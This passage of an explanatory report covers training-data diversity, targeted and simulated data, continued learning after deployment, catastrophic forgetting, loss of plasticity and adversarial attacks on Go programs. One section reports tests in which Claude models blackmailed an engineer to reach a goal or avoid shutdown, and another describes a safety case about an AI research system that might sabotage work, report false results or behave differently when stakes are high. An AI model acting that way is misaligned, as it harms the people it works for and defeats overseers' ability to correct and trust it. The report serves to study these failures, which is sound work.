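| Wording of the phrases in use | More than 100 experiments with different phrases | Effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell |
| Contrastive training, which teaches a model to match related pairs | Several models trained this way on ImageNet alone | Little or no effective robustness |
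| Source of the images | A model trained on 15 million Flickr images with almost no use of text | Effective robustness close to that of CLIP trained on the same images |

For the last test, the researchers started with a network trained on the Flickr images alone. They labeled 1.7 million images by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, then trained the network to predict these labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

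Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse training images. Their experiments are strong evidence that the source of the images matters, but weaker evidence for diversity in particular, because the researchers did not vary diversity separately and Flickr images also differ from ImageNet images in other ways.

A well-chosen training set can also be much smaller. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a standard network on 2.4 million images and found it about as robust as a CLIP model of similar design trained on 400 million. But they tested only 100 classes and had selected the training images to match those classes, whereas CLIP's training set was not built for any particular task.

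### Had CLIP already seen the test conditions?

CLIP also did well on drawings and paintings of objects, which researchers took as a sign that it could cope with unfamiliar styles. But the web contains many drawings, and if a training set includes images in the same style as the test images, the test no longer measures how a model handles a new style. This problem is called domain contamination, and removing copies of the test images does not solve it.

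*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured how the mix of natural images and renditions in the training data affects CLIP models. The researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural (mostly photographs), rendition (mostly drawings, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on these labels, used the classifiers to sort about 200 million images, and kept only the images sorted with high confidence, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different mixtures of the same total size and tested them on cleaned test sets.

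| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions such as drawings, its accuracy on them was less than half that of the model trained on a random sample. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding natural images did not reduce it. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to drawings therefore came from training on drawings.

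The result does not contradict the earlier experiments. On new collections of natural images, the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as the models trained on general web data. Models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them. Varied photographs seem to prepare a model well for other photographs, but only partly for drawings.

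### How far does diversity carry over?

Later experiments have measured how much diverse training data helps with a style absent from that data. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on mixtures of similar size and tested them on sketches. A model trained almost entirely on natural images classified 19.5% correctly. Including clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. Including sketches of the tested objects as well raised it to 44.3%. The other styles alone therefore provided a little over 40% of the gain achieved when sketches were also included.

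Adding a new kind of image for only some classes can be worse than not adding it at all. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some classes to the training data and tested the model on sketches of others, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected the model had learned that any sketch must show one of the classes it had seen as sketches. So they replaced the added sketches with ones of objects that were not possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. A developer who adds snowy pictures of pedestrians but not of cyclists might teach a car that any person in snow is a pedestrian.

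Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tested the reverse by making CLIP "unlearn" a collection of images in six styles. Its average accuracy on 33 other datasets fell from 49.7% to 45.5%. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures also fell, from 52.0% to 48.8%, so much of the loss may be general damage from the unlearning.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models can handle new conditions. Common tests of robustness add blur or noise to pictures, but web collections already contain many such images, so the researchers invented six distortions that are very rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Many models did badly, but the best matched or outperformed the best of 19 human volunteers, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. Exposure to the test conditions therefore cannot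 explain all the robustness of the strongest models, although it makes good results much more likely.

### Collecting the missing conditions

If exposure matters this much, developers can look for conditions in which their system is weak and collect data there. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested this approach in a driving simulator built from real recordings. They varied road type, season, weather, time of day and other road users, and measured how successfully a model drove for up to about seven seconds. The first model learned only from drives on country roads on dry summer days. They then added drives on country roads at night, and finally on city streets by day.

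| Test condition | Country by day | Country by day and night | Country by day and night, city by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, dry summer day | 100% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| City, dry summer day | 60.6% | 70.1% | included in training |
| City, rainy summer day | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| Country, snowy winter day | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

Adding night drives, none of them in a city, raised the score on dry city streets by 9.5 points and lowered the score in the original conditions by 1.7 points. On rainy city streets, the score fell slightly at first and rose clearly only once the training data included city streets. Each score comes from about 100 short drives, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The first model also scored higher in the city in rain than in dry weather, which suggests that the recordings differed in difficulty in ways the labels do not capture.

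Targeted data can partly replace a larger amount of data. A simpler model trained on one autumn recording averaged 51.5% in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 45.4% for one trained on five spring recordings. Mallak and Maalouf also report a gain of 11.8 points from increasing the recordings from five to 14, but the five were from spring and the 14 from summer. When both sets came from summer, the gain was only 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. These averages are only roughly comparable because the test conditions differed somewhat between models.

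The largest improvement came from a different source of diversity, a network called BLIP-2 that was pretrained on large numbers of images and captions. Giving the driving model features from BLIP-2 raised its average in unfamiliar conditions from 57.2% to 88.5%, but each decision then took about 2.4 seconds, far too long for a moving car. Features from CLIP raised the average to 86.4% and took less than a tenth of a second to compute, about four times as long as the original model's.

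Recordings of real traffic give similar results. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, sorted their recordings into 23 types of situation. They chose two rare types that their model handled badly and added examples of them while keeping the total at about 2 million short recordings. For a type of lane change, they increased the examples from 4,972 to 21,836, and the average distance between the model's planned path and the human driver's path fell by 33%. For a type of merge onto a faster road, increasing the examples from 643 to 2,569 reduced this distance by about a quarter.

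The researchers found that average error is proportional to n^(−0.188), where n is the number of recordings. Under this scaling law, reducing the error by 33% through general collection would require about eight times as much data, or nearly 15 million more recordings, compared with about 17,000 targeted ones. The comparison is approximate because the law describes average error across all situations, not just this lane change.

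Zheng and colleagues measured this improvement by comparing paths, which is easier than showing that a car drives more safely. They did not report whether the model got worse in situations that made up a smaller share of the data once the new examples were added.

Developers may not need to record every combination of conditions. In another experiment, the team removed all examples of passing an obstacle at high speed. A model trained on 2 million recordings of other situations still handled this one about as well as similar situations in its training data, apparently by combining what it had learned about driving fast and about passing obstacles slowly.

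### Why the right frequency matters

Deliberately adding rare cases to the training data improves coverage but makes those cases more common than they are in reality, which can distort a system's probabilities. Suppose 1% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of sick and healthy people to include enough sick ones. A mark on a scan is ten times as common in sick people as in healthy people. In the training data, 10 out of 11 people with the mark are sick, so the classifier will report a 91% probability of disease for people with the mark. In the clinic, healthy people outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1, so the true probability is about 9%.

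The developer can correct this by dividing the classifier's odds of disease by 99, which turns 10 to 1 into about 1 to 10. But the developer has to know how common the disease is among future patients, and the correction becomes wrong if that changes.

The best mix of training data also depends on which errors matter. Renditions made up roughly 8–14% of the web images in the CLIP experiments, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that mixtures with a considerably larger share gave the best overall accuracy on natural images and renditions. They weighted both kinds of image equally, so a developer whose users mostly submit photographs might prefer a different mixture.

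### Simulated and generated data

When real examples are too rare or dangerous to collect, developers can create artificial ones in three main ways. They can build a virtual world of roads, vehicles and weather, and generate the images a camera would record there. The simulation already contains the position of every object, so nobody has to label the images. Developers can also reconstruct a scene from real recordings and simulate the car taking a different path through it. Finally, they can use a generative model trained on real images to produce new ones.

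Son and colleagues used the third method to teach CLIP the difference between an object and the style of its picture. One model proposed 512 styles, such as pixel art, and another produced eight images in each, 4,096 in all. The instructions named no objects, to avoid linking a style to a particular kind of object. After training with these images, CLIP did better than with existing methods on the datasets least like its other training data, and about as well on more familiar ones.

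Randomising the details of artificial examples can also remove shortcuts. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of bears and dogs, and 95% of the bears but only 5% of the dogs are in snow. An animal in snow is then 19 times as likely to be a bear as a dog. If the developer generates both animals equally often on snow, grass and sand, the background no longer helps to distinguish them, and the classifier has to use features of the animal itself. In robotics, developers similarly vary the colours, lighting and camera position in a simulator, in the hope that the real world will look like another variation. Randomising works only for details that someone thought to vary. The National Academies committee likewise notes that developers can design training data to break a misleading pattern if they can anticipate it.

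Simulations still differ from reality in behaviour as well as appearance. In many driving simulators, other drivers follow simple rules or replay a recording, and in effect they often give way. A program can then pull out in front of another car without causing a crash, although the same move would be dangerous on a real road. A system trained in such a simulator could learn to rely on other drivers giving way.

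Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, show that good scores in existing tests can hide such problems. They compared the paths planned by leading systems with those of expert drivers in 151 difficult scenes from real driving. Poutine introduced at least one additional threat in 65% of the scenes, and RAP did so in 51%. These figures include poor driving that would not necessarily cause an accident. Threats in the collision category appeared in 17% of Poutine's paths and 9% of RAP's. The study gives developers a reason to check simulated results against real scenes, but it is about how driving systems are tested and does not measure the harm from training in simulation.

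### When less realistic examples work better

Training on examples that closely resemble a test can also improve the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. Earlier tests had placed the models in fictional situations where they could achieve a goal or avoid being shut down by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests.

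The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 situations like the test in which an AI system behaved properly. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. Misbehaviour fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the AI's behaviour, and to about 1% with a larger set of about 85 million tokens (short pieces of text). But training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

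A dataset much less similar to the original tests worked better. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, so the AI system had no opportunity to misbehave in the same way. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour in the original tests to the same level as training on the 85 million tokens of similar situations. The resulting model also did better in the audits.

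The quality of the answers was crucial. To produce the conversations, Claude wrote a first answer and then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values Claude should follow. A model trained on the unrevised answers misbehaved in 19% of cases. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

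Two related studies support the idea that explanations help training carry over. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues found that two models could learn different values from identical examples if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that small language models applied a behaviour more widely when their training included the reason for it.

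These results are evidence against making training data copy a test too closely, but not against making it cover a broad range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour arose largely because Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with few examples of Claude using software tools on its own. Adding tool descriptions to the chat exercises made later training reduce misbehaviour faster, even though the exercises never required the tools.

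The contrast with CLIP, which needed drawings in its training data to recognise them well, probably reflects what each system had already learned. Claude could already reason about ethical dilemmas, so training mainly had to change how it used that ability. A network trained without drawings may lack the features needed to recognise one. The Claude experiments mostly used older and smaller models, and Anthropic ran them on its own systems, so other developers may get different results.

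### The costs of realistic data

Someone has to decide which conditions the data should cover before anyone collects it. The National Academies committee observes that most machine-learning research starts with an existing dataset, whereas safety engineering requires specifying what data to collect and how good it must be. Experts list how conditions might vary in the operating domain. Developers then collect a first set of data, study how it varies and revise the list. The committee found that developers still need better tools for this work.

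Language models may be able to help list realistic image defects. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a program that prompts a language model to propose such defects for a particular use. Image-recognition models differed substantially in how well they handled these defects across six areas of use.

For a machine that moves, developers often collect training data in two stages. People first operate the machine to record good examples, and then early versions of its controller gather more varied ones. Collecting this data safely may require a special test site, or staged events such as the one Waymo held with school buses.

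Sorting the data takes further work. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 12,000 test images by hand in addition to the 19,000 web images. Their classifier identified about 121 million natural images at its normal setting, but to let few renditions through, they used a stricter setting that kept only 57 million and discarded a lot of useful material. Feuer and colleagues checked downloaded photographs one by one and found that, for some classes, only about a quarter showed the right object.

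Realistic data can also intrude on people's privacy, since the most faithful examples are often recordings of real patients, homes or streets. Developers may need consent, secure storage and limits on who can see the recordings. Removing personal details protects people but can make the data less useful. If a developer blurs every face in street recordings, a driving system cannot learn to tell whether a pedestrian is looking at the car. Developers can avoid this trade-off by using simulated people, but only if the simulated people behave enough like real ones.

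## Can a system be repaired by learning after deployment?

No training set contains every situation a system will meet, so developers also use continued learning, which changes a system's parameters or memory after release. Continued learning is meant to stop a failure from recurring, unlike a runtime safeguard, which has to be triggered each time the failure occurs.

### Four forms of continued learning

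| Form | What changes | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | Many or all parameters | On a schedule or after an alarm |
| Continuous updating | Usually a small share of the parameters | After each new result or small batch of results |
| Test-time adaptation | A few parameters or settings | For each input |
| Written memory | Stored examples or notes, while the parameters stay fixed | Whenever a person or program adds an entry |

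In periodic retraining, developers log the system's failures, find the correct answers for them, train the system further on a mix of old and new data, test it, and replace the version in use. According to *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), teams often retrain on a fixed schedule or when drift passes a fixed threshold, but a setting that suits one period can cause too many or too few retrainings in another. Each retraining takes computation and engineers' time, and replacing a working version also carries a risk.

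Waiting for an obvious failure before retraining is also wasteful. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (de Menezes Rebello, 2026) describes a gas-separation plant that uses a neural network to help choose its settings. If retraining starts only when the product breaks a limit, the plant keeps making substandard gas while it gathers new data. The proposed method starts retraining earlier, when an indicator computed from plant measurements reaches a threshold. The plant then varies its settings slightly to produce new examples, and the network trains on these, starting from its current parameters.

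Software can run the whole retraining process if sensors supply the right answers. *Event-Driven ML Pipeline Orchestration for Manufacturing* (2026) describes a system in which new data, drift or an equipment change triggers retraining. One network learns from sensor records to simulate the production line, and a control program then learns by trial and error in that simulation. Each must pass a test before the next stage begins. The stages take about 1 hour 50 minutes to 3 hours 40 minutes in total, excluding any waiting time.

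Continuous updating works in smaller steps. Once the true outcome of a prediction is known, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) applies this to a monitor that predicts whether a robot will fail. The method refits only the readout, the last part of the monitor, which turns internal numbers into a failure score. On recordings of real robots after an unannounced change of task or software, the frozen monitor had an AUROC of 53.6%, hardly better than guessing. Updating raised this to 65.6%, a clear improvement but still a weak result.

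A deployed system can keep learning only as fast as the correct answers arrive. *Continual Learning at the Edge* (2025) describes a cheese factory where laboratory analysis finds defective cheese only after production has finished, so a program that predicts the cheese's hardness cannot learn from a batch while the factory is still making it.

Test-time adaptation often uses no correct answers. The system receives an input or a small batch, adjusts itself to make the input look more like its training data, and then gives its output. Suppose one of a network's features averaged 5 in training, with a standard deviation of 2, but averages 9 on a new camera, with a standard deviation of 4. A value of 13 on the new camera is one standard deviation above average, so the system converts it to 7, which is one standard deviation above the training average. This corrects the reading if only the camera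 has changed, but it removes real information if the objects in front of it have changed.

In chip manufacturing, *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a network that estimates measurements of each silicon wafer. The main network stays stable while two small added components adjust for every wafer, which avoids retraining the whole system. On two real datasets, this approach had the best average rank among the methods compared.

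A system can learn by adding entries to a memory, without changing the network. An inspection program, for example, can store the features of pictures of good parts and flag any new part whose features are far from all the stored ones. When the factory introduces a new product, staff photograph some good examples and the program adds their features. To save space, the program can keep only a selection of entries, chosen so that every discarded entry is close to one that remains. For a language model, the entries can be text. A person corrects an answer, software saves the correction, and a search function adds it to the prompt when a similar question comes up.

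Entries in a written memory are easy to read and delete, unlike a change spread over millions of parameters. But a correction stored there helps only if the search finds it, and adding entries cannot give an inspection network a feature it lacks.

### From a new kind of failure to a repair

For systems that can hurt people, Thomas Dietterich of the National Academies committee wants an "outer loop" around the learned system. As Frueh reports, this loop would detect and characterise novelties, collect more data, and then retrain and revalidate the system. Dietterich expects it to need both automated processes and human organisations. People have work to do at every step:

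1. Detection. A monitor, a complaint or an accident report points to something unfamiliar, and somebody has to separate real novelties from false alarms. The detector in the earlier example raised 50,090 alarms a day, of which 95 were genuine. Checking each for one minute would take about 835 hours of work a day.
2. Characterisation. Engineers work out what the failures have in common. If a car brakes for no reason on ten wet evenings, the cause could be reflections, headlights or one faulty camera, and each explanation calls for different data.
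3. Collection. Staff search the logs for similar cases, record or stage new ones, and label them.
4. Retraining. This is mostly computation, though someone has to choose how much old data to include so that the system does not lose earlier skills.
5. Revalidation. Testers check that the repair works and that everything else still does. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system now fails on fewer than one in 1,000 cases of the new kind takes about 3,000 fresh cases without a failure.

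Developers can avoid some of this work. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) proposes retraining a system that predicts the quality of arc welds only when a novelty detector finds that the data have changed, so that people label fewer examples. This approach depends on the detector, because a shift that it misses won't trigger retraining. Developers can also limit how much of a system needs retraining. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) kept conventional programming for the predictable parts of a factory robot's job and used learned controllers only where the job varies.

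The loop does not protect people who encounter the failure before the repair is ready. If a fleet of cars encounters a new hazard once a day and the loop takes six weeks, the cars will encounter it another 42 times. The operator needs a safeguard in the meantime, such as keeping the cars off certain roads. The first repair may also fail, as when Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after a software update.

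### Retraining without the old data at Bosch

Retraining normally uses both old and new data, but a factory may be unable to keep its old data because of the volume, storage rules or limited computing capacity. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) developed a method called ReCL for this situation and tested it at Bosch, the German engineering company.

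ReCL recovers approximate training examples from the network itself. Training a classifier tends to push the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. The final parameters therefore depend heavily on those examples, and an algorithm can search for inputs that would have produced such parameters. ReCL then trains the network on the reconstructed examples together with the new data.

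Janetzky and colleagues report large gains from adding ReCL to existing methods, both on public datasets and on Bosch's own data. The Bosch tests covered predictive maintenance (estimating when a machine will need attention) in a high-volume precision-machining process. ReCL solves the problem of limited storage space more convincingly than the problem of rules against keeping certain data, since rebuilding similar data from the network may raise the same objection.

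### Robots that learn from recorded failures

Robots are well suited to learning from failures, because a safeguard that corrects a robot's movements also records what the robot should have done. *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called FailBank on simulated robot arms. The robots used two models, π0.5 and π0, that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A typical task was to pick up an onion and put it in a bowl without disturbing nearby bottles.

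The researchers first tried a runtime safeguard called AEGIS, which uses a control barrier function to steer the arm away from obstacles. AEGIS reduced unwanted contact but often stopped the robot from finishing its task. On the harder onion task, π0.5 succeeded 81.3% of the time by itself and 1.3% with AEGIS, because the model kept moving the arm toward the onion while AEGIS pulled it away from the bottles until time ran out.

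FailBank uses the same kind of correction as teaching material, in four steps:

1. The robot acts without interference while a "teacher" program, which knows the exact position of every object, records the correction it would have made.
2. Software discards invalid records and gives the rest a weight based on what happened next. It also keeps successful movements that needed no correction, so that the model does not unlearn them.
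3. The remaining records join those from earlier rounds.
4. A small set of added parameters is trained on all the records, always starting from the original model. The new version replaces the current one only if its error on separate data and its departure from the original model's movements stay within fixed limits.

The table gives averages over ten tasks. The contact score is the total penalty for unwanted contact caused by the robot, so lower is better.

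| | Original model | With AEGIS | After FailBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, π0.5 | 66.0% | 49.1% | 74.5% |
| Contact score, π0.5 | 47.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| Success, π0 | 47.5% | 44.9% | 54.4% |
| Contact score, π0 | 10.6 | 6.3 | 8.1 |

FailBank provided slightly less protection than the safeguard but achieved much higher success. Although the records came from a single task, picking up a mango, π0.5 also improved on most of the other tasks. On the harder apple task, its success rate rose from 8% to 34%. It never succeeded on the harder lemon task, before or after. π0 got slightly worse on both onion tasks. The acceptance check could not have prevented this because it measures how closely the new version matches recorded movements and the original model, not whether the robot completes its tasks.

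How the developer collects failures also affects how useful they are. When Cui and colleagues let the safeguard correct the arm during collection, it rescued five of 46 attempts and spoiled eight. The safeguard caused nearly 89% of the recorded failures, so they were poor evidence of the model's own weaknesses. Leaving the robot uncorrected gives better data but is acceptable only where a failure does little harm, as in a simulator.

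Performance did not improve steadily with more rounds. On the easier onion task, success peaked in the second of five rounds and contact was lowest in the third. Both then fluctuated, although the model did better after every round than the original had. The study also used only stationary obstacles and a teacher with perfect knowledge of the scene, which a real factory would not have.

### Can continued training keep the error rate low?

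*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, makes a more theoretical argument that continued training can control errors even when the inputs keep changing. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use under certain conditions. This one concerns a hypothetical AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

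Developers would first train the system through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge's verdict determines their rewards. If this works, the system gives wrong answers in only a small fraction ε of cases. Since new kinds of questions could raise that fraction after release, the developers would keep using debate to assess every answer and would retrain the system after every k decisions. This would keep the system under the same pressure to be truthful as during training.

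Buhl and colleagues express the result as a limit on the total loss, compared with a system that always behaves as intended:

total loss ≤ c × (ρk√T + ρεT)

T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most any one decision can cost, and c is a constant. The first term covers mistakes made while the system is still adapting, and the second covers mistakes the training cannot remove. If ρ = $10, k = 100, ε = 1% and c = 1, the first term is $1 million over a million decisions, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. The second term stays at 10 cents per decision however long the system runs, so continued training can keep the average loss low but cannot bring it to zero unless the judging is perfect.

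This reasoning holds only when stakes are low, meaning that the decisions made before the next retraining can together do only a little damage. A spam filter meets this condition because a few misplaced emails do little harm and the filter can learn from them. A self-driving car does not, because one wrong decision can kill someone before any retraining takes place. Retraining after every decision would not help, because the correction would still come after the harm.

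Even at the same average error rate, the probability of a disaster depends heavily on how many errors it takes to cause one. Suppose a system takes 100 actions in a session, and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad. The probability of a disaster is less than one in ten million if it takes ten bad actions, but 63% if it takes only one.

Independence is a strong assumption, especially for a system that might be trying to cause harm. Over ten such sessions, a 1% error rate allows ten bad actions, which could all occur in the same session. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose isolating the system in an offline datacentre, resetting it after each session and subjecting its final paper to further debates. They accept that their argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a system could behave well throughout training and act differently on the one occasion that matters. A partial answer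 is to judge and train on proposed actions before the system carries them out, which makes the method resemble a runtime gate.

They also consider the argument weak with current techniques. It needs a judge without serious systematic biases, and evidence that the system did not avoid certain strategies during training so that they would not be rewarded. Nobody yet knows how to obtain this evidence reliably.

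### Repairing weaknesses one by one in Go

The board game Go is an unusually clean test of repair by retraining because its rules are fixed, the best programs play far better than any human, and researchers can train an opponent to search for weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes such an opponent. It beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games, although it is otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. It won with a "cyclic" attack, in which it lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late.

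KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind, and the retrained program learned to beat the original attacker. The researchers then trained the attacker further, for the equivalent of 1,155 days on one graphics processor, and it won 47% of games against a retrained version. They still thought that with much more of the same training, attacking KataGo might eventually take too many resources.

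In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this hope on later versions with more than twice as much of that training, and tried two other defences. In the table, "search" is the number of steps the defending program uses to look ahead before each move. More search makes the program stronger, and 512 steps are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

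| Defending program | Attacker | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
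| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | New cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a different type of network | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds are the most direct test of repairing failures one at a time. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving against that attacker. The attacker then trained against the repaired program. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest attacker, and it kept its defences against earlier ones. But the attacker from the ninth round still often beat the final version, and so did a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. Training the new attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program.

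Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. A person who understands the original trick can defend against all of them about equally well, whereas KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular arrangements of stones. The "gift" attack instead induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to prevent it from recapturing. The last row of the table shows that a program built on a vision transformer had the weakness too, which rules out the explanation that it comes from the convolutional networks most Go programs use.

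The repairs did help. The new attacker won only 4% of games when the repaired program searched 4,096 steps ahead, whereas the original attacker won 97% against the undefended program. Defending against known attacks also took much less computation than finding them. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as repairing the weaknesses, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways to find varied attacks might eventually allow a full defence. However, a defender would need to find nearly all of the attacks, because an attacker needs only one that works.

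Most systems face less hostile conditions than KataGo did. Bad weather, for example, isn't designed to exploit a car's weaknesses, and many failures recur in much the same form, so a narrow repair can prevent a lot of harm. Cui and colleagues' robots even improved on tasks that had contributed no failure records. The Go results are a stronger warning for systems that people have a motive to defeat, such as spam filters or chatbot safeguards. KataGo passed every test against attacks it had studied, which suggests that developers checking any repair will learn little from replaying the recorded failure and much more from trying variations that a person would regard as the same problem.

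## What can go wrong when a deployed system keeps learning?

Continued learning can damage a system that was working well. Training on new data may erase earlier skills or gradually reduce a network's ability to learn, and feedback from users may reward the wrong behaviour. Each change also makes it less certain that pre-release tests still apply.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new data. It happens because many skills share parameters, and training on new examples adjusts those parameters without regard to the old examples.

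Even a program with two parameters can forget. Suppose a delivery company predicts delays with the formula

delay in hours = a × rain + b × ice

where rain and ice are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The first year's data include rainy days, when deliveries are one hour late, but no ice. Training therefore sets a = 1 and leaves b at 0. In winter, the company trains the program only on days with both rain and ice, when deliveries are three hours late. The program's prediction of one hour is two hours too low. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, shifts each parameter in proportion to its influence on the error. Rain and ice are both 1, so it raises a and b equally and stops at a = 2 and b = 1.

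The program now predicts icy days correctly, but it predicts a two-hour delay on ordinary rainy days, which it used to get right. With a = 1 and b = 2 it would be right about both, but the values it found fit the winter data just as well.

One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. If the company includes some ordinary rainy days in the winter training, gradient descent arrives at a = 1 and b = 2. But the company has to store the old data, which may be impossible for the reasons that led Bosch to test ReCL. If half of the training examples are old, learning from the same number of new ones also takes twice as much computation.

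Another remedy penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for the old skills. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

error on new data + (λ/2) × Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i is a parameter's current value, θ_i* is its value before the new training, and F_i measures how strongly the old answers depend on it. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. In the example, the old answers depend on a but not on b, because there was no ice. The penalty therefore holds a at 1 while b rises to 2.

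This method needs no old data, only two extra numbers for each parameter. But the penalty hinders justified changes too. Suppose the city improves its drains and rain no longer causes delays. If the penalty on a counts as much as the error on the new data, training stops at a = 0.5, and the program still predicts half-hour delays. The penalty also leaves fewer parameters free to change as a system learns more skills.

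Developers can instead freeze the existing network and train a separate module for the new data. The system then keeps its old skills as long as it chooses the right module for each input, which is hard for the same reasons that detecting unfamiliar inputs is hard. The system also grows with each module. If each is 2% of the original network's size, fifty of them double the total. If several modules share a flaw, developers may have to fix it separately in each.

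Developers can avoid all these compromises by training a new network from scratch on the old and new data together. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) as the most common way to add a substantial amount of new data, but note that the computation may cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

### Loss of plasticity

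A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things, whether or not it remembers what it learned before. Psychologists noticed this loss in small networks around 2000, and Dohare and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it extensively with modern methods.

Their main experiment used ImageNet's 1,000 classes in pairs, so a network might first learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 images and was tested on 200 others, then moved to the next pair with most of its parameters kept. The tasks were equally difficult on average, so a steady fall in scores would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

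The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixel values. Changing the size of the training steps mostly affected how soon the decline began.

In another experiment, a larger network learned 100 classes of small photographs, five at a time. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate by the end. Forgetting could not explain this, because the network continued to train on the old classes.

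The most severe failure occurred in a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by trial and error. Dohare and colleagues changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, and the robot adapted less well after each change. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed every attempt.

A network starts with random parameters, so its units (the small calculations that make up each layer) respond to different things. As training continued, many units became inactive or duplicated others, and the parameters grew larger. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input becomes negative for every example, gradient descent stops changing the unit, so it stays inactive.

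The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives a few of the least-used units new random input weights during training. Their output weights are set to zero, so the replacement does not disturb what the network has learned. In a layer of 512 units, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates, which was enough to prevent the loss in both image experiments. A penalty on large parameters also helped, but it made the robot's parameters so small that the robot could not settle on a good way of walking.

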